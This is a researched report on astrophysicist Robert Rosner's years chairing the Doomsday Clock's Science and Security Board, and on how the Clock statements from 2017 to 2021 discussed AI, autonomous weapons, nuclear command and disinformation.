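# Robert Rosner and Artificial Intelligence in the Doomsday Clock Statements, 2017 to 2021

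## Robert Rosner and how the Doomsday Clock is set

Robert Rosner (born 1947) is an astrophysicist at the University of Chicago. He co-chaired and then chaired the Science and Security Board, the panel of experts that sets the Doomsday Clock, from March 2016 or earlier until at least January 2021. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a nonprofit publisher, has used the Clock since 1947 to show how close it thinks humanity is to a catastrophe of its own making, represented by midnight. Each January the Bulletin announces a time and publishes a Clock statement, which gives the board's reasons and the actions it wants from governments and citizens. While Rosner led the board, the Clock moved from three minutes to 100 seconds before midnight, and artificial intelligence (AI) went from a passing mention in the statements to a named danger.

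Rosner comes from Garmisch-Partenkirchen in Germany and studied at Harvard. His main subject is plasma, gas so hot that its atoms have split into charged particles. A moving plasma carries electric currents and drags magnetic fields with it, and much of Rosner's work deals with the magnetic fields of the Sun and other stars. The equations for such flows can rarely be solved exactly, so the field depends heavily on computers. *It is two and a half minutes to midnight*, the 2017 Clock statement from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, also credits him with work on combustion modelling, on the instabilities that mix two fluids where they meet, and on inverse methods (the mathematics of reasoning back from a measurement to its cause), but it lists no AI research.

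Rosner was chief scientist and then, from 2005 to 2009, director of Argonne National Laboratory, a US government laboratory near Chicago with roots in the wartime atomic bomb project. He was also the founding director of the University of Chicago's Energy Policy Institute. He directed the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' Global Nuclear Future Initiative with Steven Miller, a Harvard security scholar who sat on the board with him. He therefore came to the Clock knowing a good deal about nuclear energy and large-scale computing, but he was an outsider to AI. In 2023, after he left the board, he was president of the American Physical Society.

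### His dates in office

The biographies in the Clock statements are a poor guide to dates. In January 2017 the Bulletin still wrote that Rosner had "recently stepped down" from Argonne, which he had left in 2009. Dated announcements are more useful. A Bulletin release from March 2016, which Kearney (2016) reposted on a nuclear news blog, lists Rosner and Lynn Eden, a Stanford scholar of nuclear weapons history and policy, as co-chairs. They still shared the post when the 2017 statement came out. By March 2018 Rosner was chairing alone and Eden had stayed on as an ordinary member, according to another release that Kearney (2018) reposted. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019) quoted him as chair in July 2019.

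Rosner was still chair at the January 2021 announcement, although the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' press release for it, *This Is Your COVID-19 Wake-Up Call* (2021), lists him only as a member of the board. Kranking's *Hands of Doomsday Clock stay at ‘100 seconds to midnight’* and the Bulletin's annual report, *75 years and counting*, both identify him as chair at the event. All five announcements from 2017 to 2021 therefore fall within his time as co-chair or chair. The January 2016 announcement may too, since he held the post within two months of it.

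Sharon Squassoni, a George Washington University professor, spoke as co-chair at the announcement on 20 January 2022 (Common Dreams, 2022), so by then Rosner was at least no longer the sole chair. In December 2022, Spinazze (2022) named Squassoni and Daniel Holz as co-chairs in the Bulletin and thanked Rosner, Eden and two other members whose terms had ended. Holz, an astrophysicist at Chicago like Rosner, later chaired the board alone.

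### The Bulletin, its Clock and "Pandora's box"

University of Chicago scientists who had helped build the atomic bomb in the Manhattan Project started the Bulletin in 1945. The organisation now also counts Albert Einstein among its founders. Another founder was the physicist Alexander Langsdorf Jr., one of 70 scientists who had protested against using the bomb, according to De George's profile of the Bulletin's chief executive, Rachel Bronson, in the University of Pennsylvania's alumni magazine. In 1947 the newsletter became a magazine and needed a cover. Langsdorf's wife Martyl, a painter, drew a bare clock face with the hour hand on midnight and the minute hand seven minutes short of it.

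Eugene Rabinowitch, a biophysicist and the Bulletin's first editor, set the Clock for a quarter of a century. He spoke fluent Russian and talked constantly with scientists inside and outside governments. Sam Heydt (2022) recounts that he chose the time based on those conversations and explained it in the magazine. He set the Clock to three minutes to midnight in 1949, after the first Soviet nuclear test, and to two minutes in 1953, after both superpowers had tested hydrogen bombs. When he died in 1973, a board took over. The present Science and Security Board dates from 2008, when the Bulletin divided its old Board of Directors into that board and a Governing Board, though most accounts also use the name for the board that succeeded Rabinowitch.

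Rabinowitch also gave a reason for extending the Clock, a nuclear symbol, to other threats. In her preface to the Bulletin's 2017 statement, Bronson, who took over the running of the Bulletin in 2015, cited his remark that one of its purposes was to respond to the "Pandora's box of modern science" and to offer solutions. She wrote that in 1947 a single technology had the potential to destroy the planet, and that future work in biology, AI and the cyber realm "may pose similar global challenges". This seems a fair reading of what the founder wanted. It justifies monitoring new technologies but doesn't establish how dangerous one must be before it should affect the Clock, and critics have pressed that point.

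Climate change came first. The magazine had carried articles on it since the 1960s, and it has counted towards the Clock since 2007, according to Lifehacker Australia's *How the Doomsday Clock Works* (2018). De George gives 2009 as the year it became a core topic. The 2007 date looks right for the Clock itself, because Stephen Hawking, a sponsor of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned of climate change at that year's announcement in London. The Bulletin quoted his words in *The New Abnormal*, its annual report for 2018.

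Other technologies came in more gradually, and their label changed over time. In the 2017 and 2018 statements, the board wrote of "emerging technologies". The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists then settled on "disruptive technologies", meaning dangerous technologies other than nuclear weapons and the causes of climate change. This category covered AI along with a mix of other subjects. The samples of coverage under this heading in *One Hundred Seconds*, the Bulletin's annual report for 2019, include online information warfare, an explosion at a Russian laboratory that housed the smallpox virus, and experiments that make viruses spread more easily between species.

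The word "existential" has a looser sense in the Clock statements than in some other writing on catastrophe. In 2017 the board used it to mean dangerous to the whole of humanity "or to modern civilization as we know it", so a threat could qualify without killing everyone. The board counted nuclear weapons and climate change as existential threats that year, and called the threats from emerging technologies "potentially existential" but limited for the time being. In January 2021 the board put the previous year's death toll from COVID-19 at 1.7 million but declined to call the pandemic existential, because the disease would not obliterate civilization.

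### From the November meeting to the January announcement

The board had 15 members at the time of the 2017 statement, according to its biographies. Ten worked mainly on nuclear and international security or on climate. One specialized in cyber policy, one in public health emergencies and one in intelligence, and none worked mainly on AI. The board's size has varied. Lifehacker Australia counted 19 members in January 2018, and the Bulletin listed 17 in its report on the 2021 announcement.

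Members meet twice a year and set the time at the November meeting. De George writes that Bronson asked them whether humanity was safer or at greater risk than the year before, and how the risk compared with all the other years in which the Clock has had a setting. The second question is much harder because even a slightly later time, chosen after a slightly worse year, has to make sense beside the settings of earlier years, such as two minutes to midnight in 1953 and 17 minutes in 1991. Bronson also ran the discussion, introducing topics and bringing the experts back when they stalled or wandered.

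Robert Latiff, a retired Air Force major general who joined the board in October 2019, told De George that the talks follow no set path. They last for days and end in consensus. Members agree first on whether to change the Clock, then on which direction to move it, then on how far. At his first November meeting, the board went below two minutes for the first time. Latiff remembered a debate over the pros and cons, in which some members asked the others whether they really understood what they were doing.

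The board sets the time by deliberation rather than by formula, and the time does not express a probability. Bronson told a UChicago News podcast that the Clock is "really a metaphor". The Bulletin shows some of the data that members consider on a public web page, the Doomsday Dashboard, but no rule converts the data into minutes. The reasons the board gives would also be hard to put into a formula. In 2017 it moved the hand by half a minute, its first move of less than a full minute, and explained that Donald Trump had been president for only a few days. In 2021 it wrote that the year's nuclear, climate and disinformation news might on its own justify a time closer to midnight. But it weighed this news against the arrival of a US administration that was rejoining the Paris climate agreement and had offered to extend an arms treaty with Russia, and it left the Clock unchanged. Someone else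 could weigh the same facts and choose 90 seconds, or three minutes, without making an arithmetic error.

The Science and Security Board consults the Board of Sponsors, a separate body of eminent scientists and security experts, before the time is final. The Bulletin says the Science and Security Board makes the decision "in consultation with" the sponsors, though journalists sometimes write as if the two bodies set the Clock jointly. Einstein founded the Board of Sponsors in 1948 and J. Robert Oppenheimer was its first chair, according to ASU News, the news service of Arizona State University. It had 15 Nobel laureates in 2017 and 13 in 2021. In 2017 the physicist Lawrence Krauss was the only member of both boards, because chairing the sponsors gave him a seat on the Science and Security Board. William Perry, a former US defense secretary, had succeeded him by March 2018. The sponsors of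 these years included people much closer to AI than anyone on the Science and Security Board, among them the computer scientist Eric Horvitz and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

Board members contribute to the statement in their own fields, and John Mecklin, the Bulletin's editor-in-chief, combines their contributions into one text. In 2017, Bronson praised him for "pulling together this document" so that it reflected the members' views. Steve Fetter, Asha George and Susan Solomon, three members who presented the 2021 statement, had helped to write it. Work on the text continues well past November, since the 2021 statement covers the 6 January attack on the US Capitol.

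The statements don't identify who wrote each passage. The 2017 statement, for instance, discusses nuclear power as a possible answer to climate change at unusual length, with figures on how many reactors the world would have to build. This is very much Rosner's subject, and he may have drafted the passage, but Miller, Squassoni or Rod Ewing, a specialist in nuclear waste, could equally have done so. Every sentence about AI in these statements can likewise be attributed only to the board.

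The Bulletin announces the result at a news conference in January. In 2019 it held the conference in Washington, and its leaders then met members of Congress on Capitol Hill. The 2021 announcement was the first to be held virtually, because of the pandemic. Bronson gave the opening remarks and then asked Rosner and Suzet McKinney, the board's public health specialist, to reveal the Clock. Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, the former president of Liberia, and the governor of Hiroshima spoke next, followed by the Bulletin's executive chair, the former California governor Jerry Brown. Fetter, George and Solomon then presented their parts of the statement, and reporters asked questions. The Bulletin counted 2,465 news stories about the event.

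The settings for Rosner's years as co-chair and chair, with the one before them, were:

- 2015 and 2016: three minutes to midnight
- 2017: two and a half minutes
- 2018 and 2019: two minutes
- 2020 and 2021: 100 seconds

Unlike Rabinowitch, Rosner could not move the Clock's hand on his own judgment. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, on its *Science and Security Board* page, assigns the setting of the Clock to the whole board, and the only privilege it mentions for the chair is a seat on the Governing Board. Bronson moderated the discussion and Mecklin edited the text, which left the chair as one voice in a consensus of experts. Rosner did have prominence. He welcomed new members on the Bulletin's behalf, stood beside the Clock when it was unveiled, and in January 2021 published an opinion piece with Brown at CNN. A respected chair can presumably sway a consensus more than a newcomer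 can, but that kind of influence cannot be traced in the Clock statements.

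## What the Clock statements of 2017 to 2021 said about AI

The Clock statements from Rosner's years as co-chair and chair contain very little about AI. The 2017 to 2020 statements are about seven pages each without the preface and biographies, and the board never wrote more than a paragraph and a few scattered phrases about AI in any statement. But the wording changed every January, and it is the best evidence of what the members could agree to say about AI.

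In January 2017 the words "artificial intelligence" appeared only in Bronson's preface, in her remark about future technologies. In the statement itself, the board wrote of "autonomous machine systems" and gave the example of self-driving cars, which it seems to have considered good on the whole. It warned that such systems also brought new risks, which were limited for now but could become existential "in coming decades" without good governance, and that lethal autonomous weapons would be "particularly worrisome". This discussion took up three sentences, in a section that began with Russian interference in the US election and covered the hacking of power grids first.

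The phrase does not appear anywhere in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is 2 minutes to midnight* (2018), including the preface. The board quoted its warning of the year before and wrote that it still held, since technology was, if anything, moving faster. In 2017 the board had written that autonomous weapons "would be" worrisome. It now listed them with the hacking of internet-connected devices and the misuse of gene editing as things that "already pose potential global security risks". This awkward wording probably means that work on such weapons was under way and that the harm still lay ahead.

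The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *A new abnormal* (2019) has one paragraph devoted to AI. It appears in a section on information warfare and "other disruptive technologies", which has five paragraphs on information warfare, followed by one each on biology, AI and cyber sabotage. In the four sentences on AI, the board called its progress rapid and "largely unmanaged", said it was particularly concerned about autonomous weapons, and predicted growing military, economic and social effects over the coming decades. It didn't say what the economic and social effects would be.

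The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is 100 seconds to midnight* (2020) has the most on AI of the five statements. The board now described the pace of AI development as "frenzied". It repeated its concern about autonomous weapons, added that armed forces were using AI in their command systems, and insisted that people keep control of nuclear weapons. It also warned of deepfakes (forged audio and video recordings) and of the "increasingly AI-assisted nature of militaries".

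The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *This is your COVID wake-up call* (2021) does not mention AI, autonomous weapons or deepfakes. The section that had covered AI in the two previous years deals with false information about the pandemic and with biological research. The closest reference is to "next-generation warfare", which the board listed, without explanation, among dangers that could threaten civilization in the near future. The pandemic is the obvious reason for the change, but the board did not give a reason. When it recalled the dangers it had discussed in 2020, it listed institutional decay, science denialism, aggressive nuclear postures and disinformation, but not AI.

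The board didn't use the term "AI" in its 2017 or 2018 statements, gave AI a paragraph in 2019 and again in 2020, and dropped it in 2021.

| Year and time | Wording on AI | Route to harm | Action requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017: 2½ minutes | "Artificial intelligence" in the preface only; "autonomous machine systems" in the board's text | Autonomous weapons | Institutions to address misuse of new technologies |
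| 2018: 2 minutes | No use of the term; "autonomous weaponry" | Autonomous weapons | The same institutions, with autonomous weapons named |
| 2019: 2 minutes | One paragraph; "largely unmanaged" progress | Autonomous weapons; unspecified economic and social effects | A "cooperative system" for AI, in the body text only |
| 2020: 100 seconds | One paragraph; "frenzied" progress; "AI-assisted" militaries | Autonomous weapons; AI in command systems; deepfakes (not labelled as AI) | Human control of nuclear command, in the body text only |
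| 2021: 100 seconds | None | None involving AI | None on AI |

### Weapons that kill without a human decision

Lethal autonomous weapons use software to classify targets from camera or other sensor data and attack them without a human decision. Of the dangers the board connected with AI, these weapons appear most often, in every statement from 2017 to 2020. The board put them under autonomous machines in 2017 and did not write that AI would make them autonomous until 2019.

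In 2017 the board worried about weapons that kill "without human input or supervision", and from 2018 on about weapons that kill "without human supervision". The later wording covers somewhat more weapons, because a weapon that a soldier switches on and then leaves alone has had human input but has no supervision. The change looks more like an editorial cut than a shift in policy.

A bigger problem is that the board never explained how such weapons could cause a catastrophe on the scale of midnight. A robot gun that misidentifies its targets could kill a great many people without endangering civilization. Civilization might be at risk if the weapons became so cheap that small groups could buy them by the thousand, or if two automated forces reacted to each other faster than their officers could intervene and turned a border clash into a war between nuclear powers. The board hinted at something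 like the second possibility in the 2020 statement. It saw a trend towards "highly automated, high-speed warfare", and thought that computerized, AI-assisted militaries, sophisticated weapons and more aggressive doctrines could together lead to global catastrophe. This was the closest the board came to connecting AI in conventional forces with the end of civilization, and AI was only one of the factors it listed.

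### Errors, hacking and speed in nuclear command

Nuclear command and control means the people, procedures and systems used to warn of a nuclear attack and to order and launch nuclear weapons. The board first connected it with AI in 2020. In three sentences, it argued that armed forces were now using AI in command and control, that research and experience had shown "these systems" to be vulnerable to hacking and manipulation, and that nuclear command must stay "firmly in the hands of human decision makers" because AI has "known shortcomings".

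"These systems" could mean the AI programs or the military networks they run on, but the danger is much the same. An intruder who alters the incoming data, or fools the software that interprets it, can show commanders an attack that isn't happening, and they may launch missiles in response.

An error could have the same result without any intruder. The board did not say which shortcomings it had in mind, but Michael Horowitz, a scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, had described a serious one a few months earlier. *Strangelove redux*, from the university's news service, Penn Today, quotes his point that the large data sets needed to train an AI early-warning system don't exist, so its designers would have to rely "entirely on simulated data". Such a system would have learned about nuclear attacks only from what its designers imagined, and would be most likely to fail when it met a false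 alarm of a kind that nobody had thought to simulate.

Speed makes both dangers worse, though the board discussed it separately, in the paragraph after the one on AI. It warned that hypersonic missiles, which are very fast and may carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, will leave the targeted country little time to respond and unsure what is coming. The board did not add that a shortage of time is a reason to automate, but others had. In the Bulletin article *Strangelove redux*, Field (2019) reported on a proposal by two US deterrence experts, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin. They argued that hypersonic missiles, stealthy cruise missiles and weaponized AI had cut the time for answering a nuclear attack so far that the United States needed a new command system, with AI in control of the launch. The board's demand for human control amounts to rejecting this idea, whether or not its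 members had it in mind.

The worry that leaders would have too little time to decide is much older than AI. In 2017 the board described the great danger of the late 20th century as a nuclear war "sparked by decisions made under the pressure" of a missile's short flight time, which would leave a leader only minutes to decide. Automating the decision would relieve that pressure, but it would also remove the one person who might doubt the alarm.

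The Bulletin's own journalism had covered the subject well before the 2020 statement. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Annual Report 2019*, its editor-in-chief named the story on the Lowther and McGiffin proposal one of the year's best. In December 2019, between the board's November meeting and the announcement, *As the US, China, and Russia build new nuclear weapons systems* (Field, 2019) reported on a working paper about the automation already present in nuclear command and what could go wrong if countries added riskier kinds. Horowitz was one of the three experts featured. The timing is consistent with a direct influence on the statement, but the board cited none of this coverage, so that influence is only a guess.

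This passage is the most specific thing the board wrote about AI in the five years. It's also the only place where the board describes harm from faults in AI itself rather than from its use as a weapon.

In 2021, after the attack on the Capitol, the board was also concerned about national leaders who have sole control of nuclear weapons, and it asked President Biden to give up the US president's sole authority to launch them. This is compatible with its earlier request about nuclear command, because a launch decision that has to involve several people is still made by humans, and arguably more safely.

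### Corruption of public information

The board wrote far more about false information than about AI. In 2019 and 2020 it wrote about "cyber-enabled information warfare", which is the use of the internet to spread falsehood and distrust for political ends. In 2020 it began to call this a "threat multiplier", meaning that it makes other dangers worse by weakening society's ability to respond to them. The board had already expressed this idea in 2017, when it wrote that hacking and fake news might have had an illegitimate effect on the US election. It reasoned that democracy depends on informed voters, and that voters decide what governments do about nuclear weapons and climate change.

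The 2019 statement gives the fullest account of the mechanism. The board argued that although states have always used propaganda, a large enough change in its quantity makes it a different kind of thing. The internet gives propagandists a worldwide audience at low cost, a good deal of anonymity, and the means to tailor messages to narrow groups. Their messages play on existing prejudices. As the falsehoods spread, people lose trust in government, journalism and education, the institutions that used to hold society steady. Without agreement on the facts, the public can't agree on a policy, and the nuclear and climate dangers grow while nobody deals with them.

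A falsehood could also start a war directly. In her 2017 preface, Bronson described how a Pakistani minister had responded to a made-up news story about Israel with a tweet about Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Nothing came of it, but the same exchange could happen during a real crisis. In 2020 the board wrote that deepfakes could cause misunderstandings or provocations that lead to war, and in 2021 that internet disinformation in a nuclear crisis might do the same.

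Hardly any of this is about AI. In all five years the board blamed the internet, social media and the people who lie on them. Deepfakes are the exception, since people make them with machine learning, but the board didn't mention that and discussed them in a different part of the section from its paragraph on AI. In 2021 it accused social media, search engines and other applications of exploiting the human tendency "to be misled and enraged". It didn't mention AI in that argument, although many of these services use machine learning to choose what each user sees.

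The pandemic gave the board its best evidence that falsehood multiplies other threats. The board believed that false cures, the politics of face masks and the claim that COVID-19 was not serious had led to unnecessary deaths in many countries, and that lies about a stolen election had led to the riot at the Capitol. "In 2020, online lying literally killed," it wrote. These events support the claim that falsehood can cripple the response to an emergency, but they provide little evidence about AI, because the board traced much of the harm to political figures and partisan media.

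Not everyone on the board thought "multiplier" was strong enough. Herb Lin, its specialist in cyber policy, had argued in the Bulletin in 2019 that information warfare is an existential threat in its own right, according to that year's annual report. The board did not go that far in 2020. In 2021 it called the state of public information a threat multiplier "at the very least", which allows for Lin's view without adopting it.

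### No discussion of loss of control

None of the five statements discusses loss of control, the danger that advanced AI systems act against human intentions and cannot be corrected. The board came near it in 2017, when it wrote that technology was outpacing "humanity's capacity to control it", and in 2020, when it worried about "marginally controlled AI development". But the rest of the 2017 sentence is about citizens losing faith in their institutions, and "marginally controlled" in 2020 describes the development of AI rather than the systems themselves. Both phrases seem to be about weak oversight by governments and companies. The 2020 phrase could be read as a warning about uncontrollable machines, but the board did not develop the idea.

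The omission fits the board's general outlook. In 2019, 2020 and 2021 the board affirmed that people can manage the dangers of the technology they create, and in the first two of those years it cited the arms control of the 1990s as evidence. That belief is reasonable for warheads, which don't act on their own. The board didn't ask whether it also holds for systems that do, which is the question that loss of control raises.

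### Where AI ranked

From 2017 to 2021, the board treated nuclear weapons and climate change as the two existential threats. From 2019 on, it ranked online disinformation next, as a factor that made both worse, and put AI below that in a group with other technologies. In 2019 the board wrote that these technologies "complicate and further darken" world security.

The board did not give AI as a reason for any of its three moves:

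- In 2017 it moved the Clock because of the lack of progress on nuclear weapons and climate change, damage to public confidence in democracy, and Donald Trump's statements and cabinet nominations.
- In 2018 it wrote that the greatest risks had arisen "in the nuclear realm", above all from North Korea's weapons programme. It added climate change, the use of information technology against democracies, and a breakdown in the international order that US actions had made worse.
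- In 2020 it blamed the decay of the treaties and institutions through which leaders had managed the nuclear and climate dangers.

The 2020 statement said the most about AI, and it accompanied the record setting of 100 seconds to midnight. In it, the board addressed how the world could be nearer to doomsday than during the Cold War, when the superpowers had tens of thousands more nuclear weapons. It answered that the technological threats were "at least as dangerous" as in the two previous years, and that the political arrangements for containing them had got worse. On that reasoning, AI could have contributed to the new setting only as one of the threats that leaders were failing to manage. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It Is Now 100 Seconds to Midnight* (2020), the press release for the announcement, does not include AI among its three worsening factors, which are nuclear weapons,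 climate change and "cyber-based disinformation".

The board's stated reasons don't support the claim that AI moved the Clock in these years. AI may still have influenced some members when they chose the time, since a consensus can hide individual members' reasons.

### What the board asked governments to do

Each statement ends with a list of actions for leaders and citizens. AI dropped out of these lists as the board wrote more about it.

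The board ended its seven-item list in 2017 by asking countries to create institutions to explore and address "potentially malign or catastrophic misuses of new technologies". It repeated the request in 2018, again in last place, this time naming autonomous weapons and synthetic biology. It also asked for international protocols against the misuse of information technology. The board didn't say what powers the institutions should have or who should run them, but a government that wanted to act on autonomous weapons could cite the request.

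In 2019 the board published its first paragraph on AI, but it dropped the item on new technologies from its list and kept the one on information technology. In that paragraph, the board asked for a "cooperative system" that would increase the benefits of AI and reduce its downsides. This request was vaguer than the one it replaced, and it never appeared in the list.

The omission of AI in 2020 is stranger. In the first item, the board asks the United States and Russia to start talks on cyber warfare, missile defences, the militarization of space and hypersonic technology. That list includes every military technology the board had just discussed except AI. Human control of nuclear command would have suited such talks well, because it is a concrete commitment that two governments could make to each other, but the board mentioned it only in the body of the text. In another item, the board asks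 for international norms against "the misuse of science", which might loosely include AI, though the explanation that follows is about disinformation.

Lack of space could explain some of this, since the list shrank from ten items in 2018 to six in 2019 and five in 2020. But it can't be the reason in 2021, when the list grew to sixteen items and included China's Belt and Road Initiative and the lending policies of banks. The board also asked that year for better monitoring of biological research, the other field it had singled out in 2018, but made no such request about AI.

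## What Rosner said himself, and who spoke for the board on AI

Rosner seems to have said almost nothing in public about AI. As chair he talked about nuclear weapons and climate change, and in 2023, as president of the American Physical Society (APS), he talked about energy, scientific publishing and declining respect for experts. Two other members spoke for the board on technology. Herb Lin, a Stanford scholar of cyber policy, spoke about information warfare, and Robert Latiff, the retired general, about new kinds of weapons. Latiff mentioned AI only in passing, at an announcement.

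### Rosner's words as chair

On 25 January 2018 Rosner moved the Clock's hand to two minutes to midnight while Lawrence Krauss, the chair of the sponsors, looked on. Peace and Health Blog's *Two minutes to midnight* (2018) includes a photograph of the moment and describes that year's warning as "almost entirely" about nuclear war. Rosner's quotation in the Bulletin's press release, which UChicago News adapted, is a little broader. He hoped people would take the new setting as "an urgent warning of global danger", and he said leaders should long ago have addressed "looming nuclear danger and the continuing march of climate change". He mentioned no technology other than nuclear weapons.

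The sentences attributed to Rosner also appear in the board's statement, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *2018 Doomsday Clock* (2018). Press offices often take a passage from a report and present it as a quotation from a senior person, and that is probably what happened here. Rosner presumably approved the quotation, but it is poor evidence of how he would have put it himself.

Krauss and Rosner's *We're as Close to Doomsday Today*, a Washington Post article from the same week, is more useful. In it, the two chairs explained the move to a general audience. They began with North Korea's weapons programme, then covered relations between the United States and Russia, the South China Sea, the arsenals of India and Pakistan, and the Iran nuclear deal before turning to climate change. They then complained at some length that neither allies nor adversaries could predict what the United States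 would do. They gave technology one sentence, at the end of the nuclear passage, calling cyberthreats to power grids, water supplies and military systems "a related danger". They didn't mention AI or autonomous weapons.

Much of this article is also condensed from the board's text. Its sentences on the urgency of climate change and on the American retreat from world leadership match the statement almost word for word, so what Krauss and Rosner left out is more interesting than how they phrased the rest. They dropped the board's warnings about autonomous weapons, gene editing and the use of information technology against democracies. They also changed whom the statement blamed for failing to respond to the nuclear and climate threats, from "world leaders" to "President Trump and other world leaders". So they felt free to depart from the statement, and could have added a line about AI if they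 had thought it an important reason for the new time. The omission is only modest evidence of Rosner's priorities, since he had a co-author, and newspaper editors cut articles to fit.

Rosner spoke again at the January 2020 announcement, when the Clock went to 100 seconds. According to Pullano (2020), in *Doomsday clock update*, he said the year stood out for the persistence of the "new abnormal", the board's 2019 phrase for a world that had got used to its worst dangers. "We have indeed normalized a very dangerous world," he said, naming climate change and nuclear weapons as the chief threats. This is the best direct evidence of how he ranked the dangers while he was chair, and it is especially telling because it comes from the year in which the board wrote most about AI.

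The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists quoted seven people in its January 2021 press release, but Rosner, who had revealed the time with Suzet McKinney, appears only in the photo caption. He wasn't among the four people it had quoted a year earlier either. Local reporters also quoted others. The Chicago Maroon (2020), the university's student newspaper, quoted Rachel Bronson and Jerry Brown, and WTTW News' *Doomsday Clock Stays 100 Seconds to Midnight After 'COVID-19 Wake-Up Call'* quoted Bronson and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf. The Bulletin evidently relied on its chief executive, its executive chair and its famous guests to speak to the press, which is one reason there is so little from Rosner on any subject.

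Like his remarks, Rosner's articles for the Bulletin focus on nuclear issues. The Bulletin files one, written with Eden, under nuclear risk and nuclear weapons. Another, written with Lordan and Goldberg, is about passive design, which lets nuclear reactors cool themselves by natural forces such as gravity if the pumps fail.

### After he left the board

As APS president in 2023, Rosner had his own platform and no colleagues who might have handled the subject of AI for him. He gave an interview for the February issue of APS News, the society's newspaper, about two months after the release of ChatGPT. The interviewer asked about public mistrust of science, the lack of diversity in physics, energy policy, and the questions in physics that excited him. She didn't ask about AI, but when she asked what else he had in mind for the year, he named the move to open-access journals, a review of the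 society's committees, and closer ties with other scientific societies.

Rosner said the most about the politics of science in *Continuing a legacy of leadership*, a profile from EPIC, the energy institute he had helped to found. He said scientists often come up with "uncomfortable truths" that politicians don't like. He thought the scientific roadmap for a new energy system was "relatively straightforward" and the policy roadmap much harder. He gave the American electric grid as an example of "a political problem" rather than a physics problem. It can't carry enough power to electrify transport, manufacturing and heating, and fifty separate state regulators make it difficult to reform.

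Someone with this outlook could easily agree with the board's 2020 argument about decaying treaties and institutions. Rosner didn't try to apply the outlook to AI. It suits AI less well than nuclear weapons and climate change, because experts largely know what would reduce those risks, while no one has a straightforward technical roadmap for making advanced AI systems safe.

At the end of his presidential year, he wrote a letter for the American Physical Society's *Annual Report 2023* (2023). It covers the value of varied perspectives, meetings with satellite sites in countries such as Pakistan and Cameroon, and the financial threat to subscription journals. AI comes up one page earlier, in the letter from the society's chief executive, Jonathan Bagger, who wanted to keep "unscrupulous, AI-generated papers" out of the journals.

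Rosner's later policy work has focused on energy and climate. He and three co-authors wrote a report on removing carbon dioxide from the atmosphere, which the American Physical Society (2025) released in January 2025. He became the society's editor in chief that year, according to the American Physical Society's *Robert Rosner*, which also lists him as a member of the Bulletin's Board of Sponsors. He therefore again belongs to a body that advises on setting the Clock.

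Rosner's job as editor has brought him closer to AI than the Clock did. In its *2025 Annual Report* (2025), the American Physical Society said that it had updated its policies because of the rapid rise of AI in scientific writing, and it announced *PRX Intelligence*, a journal for research in scientific AI and machine learning. In 2026 it loosened its rules. Knowledgespeak's *American Physical Society updates AI Policy for APS journals* explains that authors and referees, who could previously use AI only to polish, condense and lightly edit text, may now also use it for literature synthesis, data analysis and scientific reasoning if they disclose the tool, its version, their instructions and how they checked the results. These are the society's policies, and they concern honest authorship rather than catastrophe. Neither announcement quotes Rosner, so, like the Clock statements, they don't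 establish his opinion of AI.

### Lin on information, Latiff on weapons

Seven panelists spoke at the January 2019 announcement, and Lin covered information warfare. *Doomsday Clock Stays Close to Midnight*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US nonprofit, summarizes his argument. He said that propaganda and lies go back to biblical times but that the internet has made them far more dangerous, and that the deliberate corruption of information aggravates the nuclear and climate threats. The board made the same case in its statement that day. NTI reported no remarks from him about AI.

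Lin kept to this theme. In February 2021 he and Sharon Squassoni represented the Bulletin on Connecticut Public's *Apocalypse When?* (2021), a radio programme whose producers listed the dangers as climate change, nuclear weapons, and pandemics "fueled by misinformation and failed leadership". In January 2022, when the board complained that the corruption of public information was continuing, Common Dreams quoted him as saying that technology had "contributed mightily". He seems to have meant mainly the internet and the services that run on it. Lin was the board's strongest voice on the dangers of software, but his argument didn't depend on AI, because people can spread lies online at enormous scale without it.

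Latiff came to technology from the military. The speaker list for the January 2020 announcement, reposted in *2020 doomsday clock* (van Houcke, 2020), describes him as a fellow at the University of Notre Dame and a member of two National Academies bodies, one on intelligence and the other on international security and arms control. According to Pullano, he told the audience that information warfare was compounding the two main threats, and that AI, hypersonic weapons and biological threats had created a "witches' brew" for global conflict.

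The phrase is vivid but doesn't explain much. The pressure to automate connects hypersonic missiles with AI, but it's less clear how biological threats relate to them, unless Latiff meant only that several dangerous technologies were arriving at once. He also saw the result as conflict between states. In his remarks, as in the statement, AI matters because armed forces use it, and he gave it no more prominence than hypersonic missiles or biological threats.

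Latiff can't have brought AI into the statements, because the board published its first paragraph on AI nine months before he joined. He may have contributed the new material in 2020 on AI in command systems and "AI-assisted" militaries, which is in his field, but Lin or one of the nuclear specialists could also have done so.

A year later no one presented technology as a separate subject. Steve Fetter, who covered the nuclear part, warned in the press release that hypersonic glide vehicles, missile defences and dual-use delivery systems made miscalculation in a crisis more likely, but he did not list AI.

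### The board's expertise on AI

The board had no AI researcher at the time of the 2017 statement or in July 2018. The Synergia Foundation's *2 Minutes to Midnight* (2018) describes the nineteen members at that time as national security experts, physicists, climate scientists, one public health expert and one cybersecurity expert. Nothing suggests that an AI researcher joined before Rosner's time as chair ended, and none spoke for the board at the announcements.

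Lin's expertise in cybersecurity overlaps with AI research but is not a substitute for it. His field deals with how attackers get into a system, what they can do there, and how to keep them out. Someone who builds AI systems would know more about failures that involve no attacker, such as when a system learns the wrong lesson from its training data or pursues a goal its designers didn't intend. The board's writing on AI has roughly the strengths and gaps one would expect from its membership. It is most specific about weapons and hacking, and it leaves out loss of control. The board may have asked Eric Horvitz or Jaan Tallinn, who were among its sponsors, but the text shows little sign of their advice.

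### Whose view the statements express

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists never presented the statements as Rosner's own opinions, although he chaired the board. Its *2021 Doomsday Clock Statement* (2021) carries the byline of the Science and Security Board and lists John Mecklin as editor. In her preface to the Bulletin's *2020 Doomsday Clock statement* (2020), Bronson called Mecklin its writer. According to Leone's *It is (Still) Two Minute to Midnight* (2019), Bronson described the Clock at the 2019 announcement as "a judgment of experts".

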